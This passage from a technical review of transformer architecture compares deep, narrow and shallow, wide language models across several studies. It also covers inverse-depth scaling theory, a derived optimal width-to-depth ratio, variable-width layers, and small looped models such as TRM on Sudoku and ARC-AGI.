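| McLeish and colleagues | 500M | 45 × 768 (17) | 7 × 1,792 (256) | Deeper, on benchmarks and loss |
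| McLeish and colleagues | 1B | 36 × 1,280 (36) | 8 × 2,560 (320) | Deeper, on benchmarks and loss |
| McLeish and colleagues | 2B | 50 × 1,536 (31) | 12 × 3,072 (256) | Deeper, on benchmarks and loss |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 374M | 64 × 640 (10) | 24 × 1,024 (43) | Shallower, by 0.076 nats |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 778M | 64 × 960 (15) | 24 × 1,536 (64) | Shallower, by 0.035 nats |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 778M | 24 × 1,536 (64) | 16 × 1,856 (116) | Deeper, by 0.016 nats |
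| Fahim and Karim | 1B | 80 × 1,024 (13) | 24 × 1,792 (75) | Shallower, by 0.157 nats |
| Fahim and Karim | 1B | 24 × 1,792 (75) | 12 × 2,560 (213) | Deeper, by 0.026 nats |
| Fahim and Karim | 3B | 72 × 1,792 (25) | 40 × 2,432 (61) | Shallower, by 0.162 nats |
| Fahim and Karim | 3B | 40 × 2,432 (61) | 16 × 3,840 (240) | Deeper, by 0.034 nats |
| Fahim and Karim | 7B | 64 × 2,816 (44) | 32 × 4,096 (128) | Shallower, by 0.119 nats |

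Much of the disagreement comes from which shapes the studies compare. Whenever the shallower model had an aspect ratio above 200, the deeper one did better. Even Fahim and Karim, who argue for width, got this result twice. Most of the comparisons in which the deeper model clearly did worse involved models with ratios of 25 or less. When Ouyang and colleagues or Fahim and Karim tried five depths at one size, the best model had a ratio between 43 and 75. One study can therefore compare 36 layers with 9 and find that depth helps, while another compares 64 layers with 24 and finds that it hurts, and both can be right.

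Three rows fit the pattern less well. Fahim and Karim's 64-layer model lost at a ratio of 44, which did well in other studies, but the problems with that experiment make it a poor counterexample. The results from Liu and colleagues and from McLeish and colleagues are harder to dismiss. Both groups got good results from models with a ratio of 17, while Ouyang and colleagues found a penalty at 16.

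### Loss or benchmark scores

Liu and colleagues judged their models by benchmarks, while Ouyang and colleagues reported only the loss for each depth. Perhaps deep, narrow models are slightly worse at predicting text but better at the tasks in benchmarks. Tay's results suggest this, since shape affected performance on the fine-tuned tasks but not the pretraining loss.

McLeish and colleagues offer some support for this idea. They fitted a curve that predicts a model's average benchmark error from its loss, and their models were more scattered around it than those in an earlier study. They attribute this to the wide variety of shapes among their models. But their deeper models did better on both loss and benchmark error, so the choice of measure can't explain why their 45-layer model did well.

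Benchmark scores for small models are also erratic. Ouyang and colleagues tested two transformers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The one with 191 million parameters got 62.7% right and the one with 374 million got 47.1%, although the larger model had a much lower loss. BoolQ is one of the eight benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' average, so a swing of that size would move the average by about two points, more than twice the gain from increasing the number of layers from 12 to 30.

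### How each study counted parameters

Liu and colleagues matched their models by total size, which favours narrow models. A model with 30 layers of width 512 has 94 million weights in its blocks by the short formula, while one with 12 layers of width 768 has 85 million. Kaplan's formula predicts that this difference changes the loss by only 0.8%, but the gain in benchmark scores is also small, and the way the models were matched may explain part of it.

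The billion-parameter models of McLeish and colleagues have a similar imbalance. If the number of weights in the blocks grows as L × d², the 8-layer model has 11% fewer block weights than the 36-layer model. That could account for a difference of about 0.9% in loss.

Ouyang and colleagues also kept the total roughly fixed, so their deep models had the same advantage but still did worse. At 374 million parameters, the 48-layer model had 10% more weights in its blocks than the 24-layer one. The penalty for extreme depth would probably have been slightly larger if the count had excluded the tables. Li and colleagues did exclude the tables when they matched the sizes of their two models, so the tables can't explain the benefit in their experiment either.

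### Learning rates and training length

The choice of learning rate can easily distort a comparison of shapes. Li and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model at two peak rates, 0.0002 and 0.0005, and the higher rate gave clearly better benchmark scores throughout training. If the best rate depends on depth, training all the shapes at the same rate gives one an unfair advantage.

At 374 million parameters, Ouyang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.002 for every depth. They also tried 0.001 and 0.003 in shorter runs with 48 and 64 layers. Both rates gave worse results than 0.002, and the 48-layer run failed at 0.003. So a badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the penalty for depth at that size.

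At 778 million parameters the answer is less certain. Raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.0015 had these effects:

| Layers | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| 16 | −0.0045 |
| 24 | −0.0020 |
| 32 | −0.0010 |
| 48 | +0.0076 |

The best depth was still 24 layers. But the higher learning rate helped less as depth increased and eventually made results worse, so the 48-layer and 64-layer models might have done better at a rate below 0.001. Ouyang and colleagues reported no runs below that rate for models of that size.

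McLeish and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and starting weights for each model, using rules meant to work across sizes and aspect ratios. They also trained every model again, for 100 billion tokens, at half the learning rate. Better settings for each shape may be one reason their very deep models did well.

Training length is another possible reason. Ouyang and colleagues trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. McLeish and colleagues used about 700 for their 500-million-parameter models, and Liu and colleagues used about 2,000 for their smallest models. A ratio of 17 did well in the two studies with far more training, perhaps because deep, narrow models learn more slowly at first. None of these experiments isolates the effect of training length, but McLeish and colleagues saved a copy of each model every 2 billion tokens and published more than 4,000 of these copies, so other researchers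 could look for it.

### Depth costs time

Equal-sized models of different shapes need similar numbers of operations, but the deeper ones usually take longer to run. A computer can split a large matrix multiplication among many processing units working in parallel, but it must finish each layer before starting the next. A deep, narrow model therefore runs as a longer series of smaller multiplications than a wide, shallow one.

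McLeish and colleagues measured both training operations and GPU-hours, the total time used by all the graphics processors. The models with the lowest loss were mostly deep for a given number of operations, but mostly wide for a given number of GPU-hours. A developer with a fixed amount of processor time could therefore do better with a shape that looks worse when models are compared by operations.

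This result depends on how the training program divides the work. McLeish and colleagues used tensor parallelism, in which several processors share the multiplications within each layer. They did not use pipeline parallelism, in which different processors hold different layers and work on different batches of text at once. They warn that their conclusion about time may not apply to other arrangements. Another team can check it on its own hardware by running each shape for only a few steps, measuring the time per step and combining those times with the published losses.

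The penalty isn't always large. In Fahim and Karim's log, the 64-layer model took 4% less time than the 32-layer one for almost the same number of steps, but it needed 10% fewer operations, so each operation took about 6% longer. The paper's other inconsistencies make this figure less reliable.

Depth also affects how quickly a trained model responds, because each token has to pass through every layer before the model can start on the next one. Bian and colleagues (2025) found that response times could differ by a factor of up to 3.5 between models of the same size because of their shape. The difference may be smaller on phones, where Liu and colleagues describe moving the weights from memory to the processor as the main delay. This step takes about the same time for any two models with the same number of weights.

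Deeper models also need more memory for their intermediate results. At a fixed number of weights, this memory grows with L × d, and therefore with the square root of the depth. Li and colleagues' 36-layer model needed about twice as much of this memory during training as their 9-layer model.

The same arithmetic applies to the keys and values that a model stores while it generates text, unless its heads share them. For a text of 4,096 tokens, Ouyang and colleagues' 24-layer model with 374 million parameters needs about 403 megabytes for its keys and values. The 64-layer version needs about 671 megabytes, nearly as much as the 732 megabytes its weights need at two bytes each.

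## What layers do inside trained models, and the best ratio of width to depth

Most layers in a trained language model make small, similar changes to each token's vector. One explanation is that the layers act like repeated estimates whose errors partly cancel. In that case, the part of the loss that depends on depth should be inversely proportional to the number of layers. Combining this with a similar rule for width gives a formula for the best ratio of width to depth, which one estimate puts at about 64. By this formula, a model with half or twice the best ratio does only slightly worse.

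### How much each layer changes a vector

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, ran 4,800 web documents through trained models and measured how many degrees each layer turned each token's vector. (MobileLLM's first author is a different Liu, from a different group.) Zero degrees means the vector's direction did not change, and 90 degrees means the new direction has nothing in common with the old one.

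In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned token vectors by nearly 90 degrees, while most of the layers in between turned them by about 26 degrees each. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The other 0.4% had vectors that stopped changing after the first few layers, and the tokens the researchers checked from this group were the first in their documents.

The middle layers also turned the vector by smaller angles in deeper models. Across the Pythia models, the average angle was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Qwen-2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar results, except that OPT's last layer did not turn vectors by a large angle on average.

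### Three pictures of depth

Liu and colleagues compared these measurements with three ideas about what layers do.

The first is composition, in which each layer builds on the results of the one before. Early layers might handle grammar and later ones meaning. If so, simple inputs should need fewer layers, and a deeper model should have the same early layers as a shallower one and add new kinds of processing on top. The researchers found that almost no tokens finished early, and that extra layers made all the middle steps smaller. They therefore rejected composition for most layers.

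In the second picture, the vector follows a smooth curve from input to output, and each layer takes one straight step along it. With more layers, the steps are shorter and follow the curve more closely.

The third picture is averaging. Each layer makes a rough estimate of the whole change the vector needs and contributes a small share of the total. Because the layers' errors differ, they partly cancel.

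The last two pictures both explain why the angles shrink, but they predict different effects on the loss:

- With averaging, each of the L layers contributes an error of about 1/L. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number, which gives √L × 1/L = 1/√L. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/L.
- On a smooth path, each straight step misses the curve by about 1/L². The total error is √L × 1/L² = 1/L^1.5, and the loss falls as 1/L³.

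Doubling the depth should therefore halve the depth-related loss if layers average, and cut it to an eighth if they follow a smooth path.

To test these predictions, the researchers trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When all the layers of the 128-layer network had the same weights, so that its vectors followed a smooth path, the exponent started near 1 and rose to about 3 as training continued. When its layers had independent random weights, the exponent stayed near 1. In that case, the imitating networks also changed their vectors much as real language models do.

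An exponent near 1 does not prove averaging, because incompletely trained networks on a smooth path also showed it. The directions of the layers' changes are better evidence. On a smooth path, neighbouring layers should change a vector in nearly the same direction, but in real models the directions had little in common. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

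Their results also allow for a limited kind of composition, in which groups of layers have different jobs and the layers within a group average their errors. The researchers illustrated this with Pythia-12B and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". They corrupted the vectors for "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored one vector at a time. Two groups of layers mattered. The earlier group combined the tokens of the name and retrieved related facts, and the later group selected the city.

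### Removing layers from a trained model

If layers average, a model should still work after losing a few of them. *Tapered Language Models* (Bayat, Behrouz and Courville, 2026) cites several studies, including *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers could remove many layers, especially late ones, with little loss of performance. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lad and colleagues in which deleting or reordering layers did little harm. If every layer depended on the exact result of the one before, either change should have done serious damage.

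Csordás and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models use their depth efficiently and, according to Liu and colleagues, found that models fail to exploit the way many problems break down into smaller parts.

Removing a layer from a trained model is different from training a shallower one, so these results don't mean that a developer could have left the extra layers out from the start. In the equal-size experiments, models with 6 to 9 layers did worse than models with 36 or 48.

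### Superposition and the effect of width

The proposed explanation for the effect of width is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as whether a sentence is in French. Researchers often picture each feature as a direction in a vector space. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, so if a model has more than d features, some of their directions must overlap.

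*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that superposition works when features are sparse, because few are then active at once and nonlinear steps can filter out much of the interference. For example, three features can share two dimensions by pointing 120 degrees apart. When one is active with a strength of 1, the reading for each of the others is −0.5, and a ReLU sets these false readings to zero.

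Extra width reduces the remaining interference. For two random directions in d dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/d, so the typical overlap is about 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.018 at 3,072. If the loss grows with the square of the interference, the width-related part should fall as 1/d. Sun and colleagues note that this result depends on the features being fairly balanced, with none vastly more common than the rest.

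### Measuring the two exponents

To test both rules on real models, Liu and colleagues split the usual term for model size into two:

loss = c_m / d^α + c_ℓ / L^β + a term for training data + a constant

Here c_m and c_ℓ are the coefficients for width and depth, and α and β are the exponents. The constant is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data.

They fitted the formula to results from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments, using losses that other researchers had reconstructed from the published paper. They dropped the 40 points with the highest loss, which left 203. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 and the depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, both consistent with 1. On average, the formula's predictions were within 0.4% of the actual loss.

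They then replaced L with L − 2, because the first and last layers behave differently from the rest. The depth exponent became 1.1 ± 0.2. This slightly supports the averaging explanation, which is supposed to apply only to the middle layers.

### Deriving the best ratio

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, set both exponents to exactly 1. The best shape for a given number of weights is then the one that minimizes

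c_m/d + c_ℓ/L

while d² × L stays fixed at some value K, because the number of weights is about 12 × L × d². The derivation takes four steps:

1. Since d² × L = K, the depth is L = K/d², and the loss to minimize becomes c_m/d + c_ℓ × d²/K.
2. At the minimum, the slope with respect to d is zero: −c_m/d² + 2 × c_ℓ × d/K = 0.
3. Putting K = d² × L back in gives 2 × c_ℓ/(d × L) = c_m/d².
4. Multiplying both sides by d² and rearranging gives d/L = c_m/(2 × c_ℓ).

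At the best ratio of width to depth, the width-related loss is exactly twice the depth-related loss, because a 1% increase in width adds as many weights as a 2% increase in depth.

Liu and Gore used the Chinchilla results to estimate c_m at 381 and c_ℓ at 2.98, which gives a ratio of 63.9. Their published figure, based on repeated fits to resampled data, is 64.4 ± 5.8. For the Pythia models they got 37.2 ± 6.7. The stated uncertainties don't easily explain a gap this large, but Liu and Gore expect the coefficients to depend on the training data and design details.

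### What a poor ratio costs

Suppose a model has x times the best ratio and the same number of weights. Its width is x^(1/3) times the best width, and its depth is x^(−2/3) times the best depth. At the best shape, the width term is two-thirds of the size-dependent loss and the depth term is one-third, so the size-dependent loss changes by a factor of

(2 × x^(−1/3) + x^(2/3)) / 3

| Ratio compared with the best | Ratio if the best is 64 | Increase in size-dependent loss |
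|---|---|---|
| One-eighth | 8 | 42% |
| One-quarter | 16 | 19% |
| Half | 32 | 5% |
| Equal | 64 | 0% |
| Double | 128 | 6% |
| Four times | 256 | 26% |
| Eight times | 512 | 67% |

These percentages apply only to the part of the loss that depends on size. For a model with 24 layers of width 1,024, that part is about 0.5 nats by Liu and Gore's coefficients, so a 6% increase is 0.03 nats. For GPT-3, that part is only 0.06 nats. GPT-3's ratio of 128 is double the best, which raises its loss by about 0.003 nats.

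For a model of GPT-3's size, Liu and Gore's formula gives a best depth of about 150 layers. Levine and colleagues' rule gives 80, and Fahim and Karim's gives 23. According to Liu and Gore's formula, using 80 layers instead of 150 would raise the loss by less than 0.01 nats, so it is hard to tell from ordinary training results which of those two depths is better.

Liu and Gore report that any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. Reducible loss is everything above the constant, including the part due to limited training data. When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between size and data, limited size and limited data each account for half of the reducible loss by their formula. A 5% increase in the reducible loss is therefore a 10% increase in the size-dependent part, which the penalty formula gives at ratios of 24 and 158. This range is slightly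 narrower than theirs, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the best ratio.

### How well the formula fits the training experiments

Ouyang and colleagues' ten ordinary transformers are a good test because they cover five shapes at each of two sizes. The table gives each model's extra loss compared with the 24-layer model of the same size. The predictions come from adding 381/d and 2.98/L.

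| Layers | Predicted, 374M | Measured, 374M | Predicted, 778M | Measured, 778M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 48 | 0.062 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 64 | 0.146 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.035 |

The formula ranks all five shapes correctly at both sizes, although its coefficients come from different models trained on different text. At 48 and 64 layers, it predicts a penalty roughly twice as large as the measured one.

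It also identifies the better model in Li and colleagues' comparison and in McLeish and colleagues' widest comparisons at 1 billion and 2 billion parameters. In each case, the shallower model had a width-to-depth ratio above 250.

Other results fit less well:

- Kaplan and colleagues' six-layer model has a ratio of 715. The formula predicts that its loss should be 0.29 nats higher than the 48-layer model's. The measured gap was at most 3% of the loss, which is less than 0.1 nats.
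- The 12-layer MobileLLM design has a ratio of exactly 64. The formula predicts a loss 0.10 nats lower than that of the 30-layer design, but the 30-layer design had the better benchmark scores.
- The deepest model in McLeish and colleagues' 500-million-parameter group did best with a ratio of 17, where the formula predicts a penalty of about 18% of the size-dependent loss.
- At 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts almost no difference between Fahim and Karim's two models, and they measured 0.119 nats. Their experiment had serious problems, so this mismatch counts for less.

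In most of these cases, extreme shapes did better than the formula predicts. The formula seems to work well for ratios between about 30 and 120, but to overestimate how much worse models perform far outside that range.

### Doubts about a single best ratio

The Chinchilla data contain few independent combinations of depth and width. Liu and colleagues found that depth in those models grew roughly as width to the power 0.67. A term in 1/L therefore behaves much like a term in 1/d^0.67, which is hard to tell apart from 1/d over a limited range of sizes. The Pythia estimate is based on even less data, because Liu and Gore fitted three numbers to only six models.

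As one check, Liu and colleagues repeated their fit on 200 random resamples of the data. The depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02, but resampling should give a spread closer to the ± 0.3 of the main fit. The small spread may come from the settings of the fitting program, so the result shouldn't count as a precise measurement of the exponent.

Sun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against a constant ratio. They trained models of 152 shapes at twelve sizes from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. The best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 40 at the largest. In a smooth curve fitted to all the results, the best depth grows as the parameter count to the power 0.46, whereas a constant ratio would give a power of one-third. By the short formula, a model with 40 layers and 50 million parameters has a width of about 320, so its ratio of width to depth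 is only 8.

Sun and colleagues used small models that read text one byte at a time, and they did not tune the training separately for each depth. A formula with separate terms for depth and width predicted the loss at model sizes left out of the fit almost as well as their curve did, and it identified the best shapes more accurately. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the figure of 64 than against treating depth and width separately.

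In *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much higher best ratio, between about 100 and 250. Their 113-million-parameter models had an unusual feed-forward part that narrows the vector and then widens it. The best ratio may well differ for such a design.

### Do the exponents depend on the data?

In some other theories, the exponents depend on the training data. One of these, by Bordelon and colleagues, mainly covers linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether leaving it out matters in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity in Attention*. In their harder task, the model had to find the two examples in its prompt that were most similar to a new input and average their labels. With linear attention, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax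 attention, it kept falling roughly as 1/L for every kind of data they tried, because each layer could focus on the relevant examples.

The result has limited scope because averaging was built into the main experiment. Each layer contributed 1/L of the output and worked from the same unchanged examples. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of inverse-depth scaling after removing some of these simplifications, but they did not test language models. Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore worked on all three papers that argue for inverse-depth scaling, so experiments by other groups are especially valuable.

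### What average loss can hide

The formula describes the loss averaged over all tokens, so it could miss much of the value of depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's task of tracking rearranged objects needs many layers, but few tokens in ordinary text require such long chains of steps. Suppose one token in a thousand does, and a deeper model lowers the loss on those tokens by 2 nats. The average loss would fall by only 0.002 nats, less than the difference between two training runs of the same model. A developer who cares about such problems might reasonably choose a deeper model than the formula gives.

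### Layers of unequal width

If the first and last layers do different work from the middle ones, giving every layer the same number of weights may be wasteful. Two groups tested this in 2026.

Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, varied the width of whole blocks. A narrow block reads and updates only part of the vector, and the remaining entries skip it unchanged. Of several designs with 500 million parameters, the best was wide at both ends and narrow in between, although the researchers had first expected wide middle layers to work best. In their standard version, the narrowest layer is three-quarters of the way through the model and has 30% of the usual width.

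| Parameters | Loss with equal widths | Loss with a narrow middle |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.452 | 3.430 |
| 500 million | 3.138 | 3.099 |
| 1 billion | 2.926 | 2.890 |
| 2 billion | 2.751 | 2.726 |

The average layer was also about 11% narrower, even though the parameter count was the same. This is possible because the number of weights in a block grows with the square of its width. Two blocks of widths 1 and 7 have as many weights as two of width 5, since 1 + 49 = 25 + 25, but their average width is 4. A lower average width reduces the memory needed for keys and values.

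Wu and colleagues fitted curves to all four sizes and estimate that their design could match the 2-billion-parameter standard model with 22% less training computation. But current software works best with identical layers, so the time saved could be smaller.

Bayat and colleagues kept the width d constant and changed only the feed-forward width, reducing it gradually from 1.5 times the usual value in the first layer to half the usual value in the last. In a model with 440 million parameters, perplexity dropped from 16.28 to 14.44, a fall in loss of 0.12 nats. In a simpler test with three groups of layers, putting the extra weights in the late layers instead made the model worse.

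The gain of 0.12 nats is surprisingly large. A straight-line decrease between the same two values gained only 0.02 nats, even though the two versions' feed-forward widths differed by at most about 11% of the usual value in any layer. In larger standard transformers, the gain on Wikipedia text was about 0.02 nats at 760 million parameters and 0.01 at 1.3 billion. These smaller gains are probably a better guide to what the method can do.

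Bayat and colleagues offer an explanation based on measurements in GPT-2 models. The later a feed-forward part comes, the more its output points in the same direction as its input vector. Late layers therefore seem to reinforce existing information more than they add to it, and may need fewer weights as a result.

Both designs take weights away from the layers about three-quarters of the way through, but Wu and colleagues make the last layers wide, while Bayat and colleagues give them the narrowest feed-forward parts of all. The two groups changed different parts of the block, so both could be right. Bayat and colleagues note that earlier studies of unequal layers also disagreed about the best arrangement, probably because they set up their experiments differently.

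## What networks with very few layers can do

Networks with one or two layers can write simple children's stories or solve hard Sudoku puzzles if they are trained only for that kind of task. The Sudoku solvers run the same two layers hundreds of times per puzzle, so they do far more computation than a single pass through their few million weights would require. Some language models also reuse their layers, but only a few times.

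### Stories for three-year-olds

In 2023, models of about 125 million parameters, such as GPT-2 small, could rarely write more than a few coherent words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether such models struggled because English was too hard for them or because ordinary training text contained too many facts for them to absorb.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the short stories in the TinyStories dataset, which were meant to use only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. These models tend to write similar stories each time, so each prompt gave them a random verb, noun and adjective to use, drawn from a list of about 1,500 words. Many prompts also asked for a random feature, such as a plot twist or a bad ending.

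Eldan and Li trained small transformers on the stories, with 1 to 12 layers, widths of 64 to 1,024 and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. They give sizes from about 1 million to 80 million parameters, although the largest shape in their results, with 12 layers of width 1,024, has 151 million weights in its blocks by the short formula. Each model completed about 50 unfinished stories ten times each, and GPT-4 marked the results out of ten:

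| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency with the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, 774 million parameters | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 |
| 1 layer of width 1,024 | 7.77 | 6.36 | 7.47 |
| 8 layers of width 512 | 8.34 | 6.85 | 8.95 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 |

The one-layer model has about 21 million parameters, 12.6 million in its single block. It writes fluent stories and scores well above GPT-2 large, which is more than 35 times its size. The test favors the story models because they trained on the same kind of text, while GPT-2 trained on general web pages. GPT-4 graded the stories and also helped write the training stories, so its grades may favor models that imitate their style.

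GPT-4's marks are also rough. In one unfinished story, a girl called Lucy is stuck on a wall after her ladder falls. The one-layer model continued, "Lucy quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy." GPT-4 gave this completion 7 out of 10 for consistency.

### Two layers or eight

One of Eldan and Li's models has a quarter as many layers as another and twice the width, so the two have the same number of weights in their blocks.

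| Weights in the blocks | Shallower model | Loss | Deeper model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 million | 2 × 128 | 1.92 | 8 × 64 | 2.08 |
| 1.6 million | 2 × 256 | 1.60 | 8 × 128 | 1.65 |
| 6.3 million | 2 × 512 | 1.39 | 8 × 256 | 1.38 |
| 25.2 million | 2 × 1,024 | 1.27 | 8 × 512 | 1.20 |
| 12.6 million | 1 × 1,024 | 1.49 | 4 × 512 | 1.27 |

In the first four rows, two-layer networks do better than eight-layer networks at the smallest sizes and worse at the largest. Levine and colleagues saw the same pattern in ordinary text, where extra depth helped only above a certain size.

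But the wider model in each pair also has twice as many weights in its vocabulary table. In the smallest pair, the two-layer model's table has 1.28 million weights and the eight-layer model's has 0.64 million. Each table is larger than the model's blocks, so the two-layer model is about 60% larger in total. An eight-layer model of the same total size would have a width of about 90 instead of 64. Interpolating between the losses at widths 64 and 128 suggests its loss would be about 1.87, slightly better than the two-layer model's 1.92. The same calculation for the second pair gives about 1.56, compared with 1.60 for the two-layer model. The advantage of two layers at small sizes may therefore come entirely from the larger table.

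The last row shows a much bigger difference. One layer of width 1,024 does worse than four layers of width 512. It also does worse than two layers of width 512, which have half as many weights as the single layer. This is probably partly because a single attention layer has trouble copying earlier patterns.

### Facts, context and instructions

Eldan and Li suggest that knowledge of facts depends more on width, while keeping track of context depends more on depth. Their one-layer model completed some factual prompts correctly but failed every prompt that required it to remember details such as the characters' names. A model with eight layers of width 64 got no facts right but passed several of the memory tests.

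This is weak evidence for separate roles. The one-layer model's block has 32 times as many weights as the narrow model's eight blocks combined, so its size alone may explain why it got more facts right. The factual test had only nine prompts, with one completion each. The one-layer model gave Spanish as the language of France, and a model with eight layers of width 512 gave English.

The pairs with equal block weights are a fairer test. They include scores for models trained on a second version of the stories, in which each story came with instructions, such as words to include or a plot summary to follow.

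| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Following instructions | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,024 | 7.77 | 7.47 | 6.09 | 6.42 |
| 4 × 512 | 8.35 | 8.50 | 8.34 | 7.36 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 8.22 | 8.52 | 8.04 | 7.24 |
| 8 × 512 | 8.34 | 8.95 | 8.05 | 7.26 |

Going from one layer to four raised the score for following instructions by 2.25 points, far more than it raised the score for grammar. Going from two layers to eight didn't change the instruction score but improved consistency. So following simple instructions seems to need a second layer but not many more.

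The claim that factual knowledge depends on width has held up less well. In the MobileLLM study by Liu and colleagues, depth helped even more with factual questions than with common-sense ones. Their models were much deeper and trained on ordinary text, so width could still limit factual knowledge in very small networks, but this isn't a general rule.

### Running the same layers again

A model can get more depth from the same weights by running its layers several times. A stack of L blocks run R times has an effective depth of L × R. The computation grows with effective depth, while the number of weights stays at about 12 × L × d², where d is the width. Two blocks of width 512 have 6.3 million weights. Running them 12 times takes as much computation as running 24 separate blocks once, which would have 75.5 million weights.

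In a looped model, each pass starts from the result of the one before, so the same weights produce a different update each time. But sharing weights prevents the layers from specializing as they can in an ordinary 24-layer model, where the last layer can do a different job from the first. Dehghani and colleagues built a looped transformer, the Universal Transformer, in 2018.

The idea drew wide attention in June 2025, when Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters in two four-layer networks, one of which runs more often than the other. Its effective depth is 384 layers. Wang and colleagues justified the design by analogy with the brain.

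### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced HRM's two networks with a single network of two layers, each of width 512. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) works with three sets of vectors: the puzzle x, its current answer y, and a set of working notes z. It solves a puzzle as follows:

1. The network takes in the sum of x, y and z and produces new notes z. It does this six times, with the answer unchanged.
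2. The network takes in only y and z and produces a new answer y. The absence of x distinguishes this step from the first, so one network can learn both jobs.
3. The model repeats steps 1 and 2 until it has done three rounds of seven runs, or 21 runs.
4. The model keeps y and z and starts again from step 1. After 16 such repetitions, an output layer turns y into the final answer.

Each run passes through two layers, so one repetition has an effective depth of 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers, and all 16 together have 672. By the short formula, 672 separate blocks of this width would have 2.1 billion weights. TRM's two blocks have about 6.3 million, most of the 7 million parameters Jolicoeur-Martineau reports for the model.

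During training, the program compares its answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights after every repetition. To save memory, it works backward through only the last of the three rounds. HRM went back less far, through only the final run of each network. In TRM, going back through the whole round raised accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%.

Other versions show what else affected performance. Every model in the table below was trained on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, with many shuffled copies of each, and tested on 423,000 new ones.

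| Model | Layers stored | Effective depth per repetition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 8 | 24 | 55.0% |
| TRM | 2 | 42 | 87.4% |
| TRM with less repetition | 2 | 12 | 73.7% |
| TRM with more repetition | 2 | 72 | 84.2% |
| TRM with four layers | 4 | 48 | 79.5% |

An ordinary network with 27 million parameters and no repetition solved none of the puzzles. Repetition helped TRM, but only up to a point. Adding layers made TRM perform worse, even at about the same effective depth. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the extra weights let the network memorize its few training puzzles, but has no theory of why repetition works so much better than a larger network. Two layers may not be the best choice when training data is plentiful.

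The Sudoku version also replaces attention with a learned matrix that mixes information between fixed positions on the board. Accuracy fell to 74.7% with attention, but the matrix did badly on larger puzzles, so TRM uses attention for those.

### ARC-AGI scores in 2025 and now

TRM became famous for its scores on ARC-AGI, a series of colored-grid puzzle tests. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of grids, with one grid in each pair showing the other after a change. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

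TRM solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. At the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%, and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% and 1.3%. Grok 4, another large model, already scored higher than TRM, at 66.7% and 16.0%.

Large models have since nearly solved both tests. ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, publishes current scores in *Results*, and the table below shows two recent entries.

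| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (2025) | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | Public |
| TRM (2025) | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | Public |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Not published | 98.5% | 93.8% | Hidden |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | Not published | 98.5% | 95.8% | Hidden |

The small models' scores come from an easier version of the test. ARC Prize normally tests large models on puzzles it keeps off the internet, as in its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), but Jolicoeur-Martineau tested TRM on public puzzles. When ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% and 2%.

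A pre-trained TRM was also entered in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, which limits the computation each entry can use. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that it scored about 10% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 6.67% on hidden ones. The winning entry scored 24% (ARC Prize, 2025).

### What produces the scores

HRM and TRM are trained on the example pairs from the puzzles they will be tested on, but not on the test answers. Large language models instead get a puzzle's example pairs in their prompt. HRM and TRM learn a separate vector for each puzzle, which indicates the rule to apply, so they need more training to solve a new puzzle.

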